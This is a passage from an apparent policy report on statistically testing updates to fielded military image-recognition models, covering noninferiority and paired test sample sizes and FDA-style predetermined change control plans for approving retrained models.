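A better test, known as a noninferiority test, starts by assuming that the new model is two points worse and approves it only if the results count strongly against that. Testers choose two probabilities in advance. Here, a model that has lost exactly two points has a 5% chance of passing, and a model that has lost nothing has an 80% chance. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of inputs per model is

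n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 2,800.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% and 80% chances. Each answer, counted as right or wrong, has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, and the factor of two accounts for chance variation in both models' results. The whole test takes about 5,600 labeled inputs.

With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 percentage points. The new model passes if its measured accuracy is no more than 2 − 1.645 × 0.8, or about 0.7, points below the old model's. A model whose true accuracy is one point lower would pass about a third of the time. Reducing the permitted loss from two points to one would quadruple the required sample, to about 11,100 inputs per model.

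The calculation assumes independent inputs, so 2,800 successive frames from one flight wouldn't be enough. An average can also hide a serious loss. If one old type of mine makes up 1% of the test inputs and the fielded model recognizes 90% of those mines, a new model that misses them all loses only 0.9 points overall. Testers should set a separate limit for each important type of object, with enough examples to check it.

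### Testing both models on the same inputs

Testers can usually use far fewer inputs if they test both models on the same ones. Some pictures are hard for any model, and if each model is tested on a separate sample, the new model might get more of the hard ones by chance.

Only the inputs on which exactly one model is right affect the measured difference. Let D be their share of all inputs. If the two models are equally accurate, the number needed is

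n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / 0.02².

| Share of inputs on which exactly one model is right | Shared inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 310 |
| 6% | 930 |
| 10% | 1,550 |
| 18%, if the models' errors are unrelated | 2,780 |
| 20%, if the models never err on the same input | 3,090 |

A retrained model usually repeats many of its predecessor's mistakes, so D should be well below 18%. Even the worst case requires far fewer inputs in total than two separate samples. The figure for 2% is rough because the result would depend on about six inputs.

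Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. When both models give the same answer for a picture, they are either both right or both wrong, so that picture can't change the difference between their error counts. If D is 6%, reviewers need to label only about 56 of the 930 pictures, plus any on which the models give different wrong answers.

Labeling only the images on which the two models disagree can't show how accurate either model is. If both mistake a disguised missile launcher for a truck, they agree, and no reviewer looks at the picture. A model can therefore pass a paired regression test and still be unfit for a new theater, so testers also have to check its error rate there against the limit.

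### Approving changes in advance

A force could decide before an update which changes it will accept and what evidence each one needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

A device maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

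1. **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model to accept images from another scanner.
2. **A modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and sets the results the update has to achieve.
3. **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

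Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without filing a new marketing application. An update that fails the agreed tests can't be released under the plan. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

For a fleet, the main argument for approving such a plan in advance is speed. Project AMMO cut the time needed to deploy a model to less than a week. If each update then waited three months for approval, the wait would be more than nine tenths of the total time, and crews would keep using a model with a known fault. Advance approval also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so a program office can't lower it to pass a model that did poorly.

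A program could make a similar arrangement under the Department of Defense's test manual. Test plans must explain when, how and how often engineers will train a model, and identify the regression tests and validation that training requires. A program could combine those details with fixed limits and ask for approval of the whole plan. The plan could also include a way to return to an earlier version, which the manual lists among the safeguards for fielded systems.

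A new independent decision is most justified when the flag rate has risen for a reason nobody foresaw. A plan can allow for another sonar or a known type of seabed, but an enemy may choose a disguise because the plan's tests don't include it. The medical comparison is weaker here, because diseases don't deliberately evade detection.

Small losses can also add up under a standing approval. If each monthly update loses one point and is compared only with the version before it, the model could be 12 points worse after a year even though no update exceeded the two-point limit. Testers should therefore compare every candidate with the last version that received an independent decision. They should also replace some of the test inputs regularly, because engineers who see repeated results can end up fitting their models to the test.

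A reasonable policy is to approve routine updates in advance and require a new decision when the intended use or the conditions go beyond what the existing evidence covers.

| Situation | Suggested decision |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, same objects and tested conditions, all limits met | Release under the approved plan |
| New sensor or seabed named in the plan, with independent test data available | Release under the plan after the agreed tests |
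| Retrained model for a new type of target or an unforeseen condition | Fresh independent decision |
| Unchanged model in untested conditions | Restricted use, then a fresh decision based on new labeled inputs |
| Update that fails a limit | Keep or restore the earlier version where it is still fit for use |

An interim approval could be useful for an unchanged model in untested conditions, as long as it has an end date and a narrow purpose. In a newly murky strait, for example, crews might use the model for 30 days to choose where to search first, but not to declare an area clear. Meanwhile, testers would label a random sample of flagged and unflagged pictures. The approval would lapse on the end date unless they had shown that the model's error rate was below the limit.
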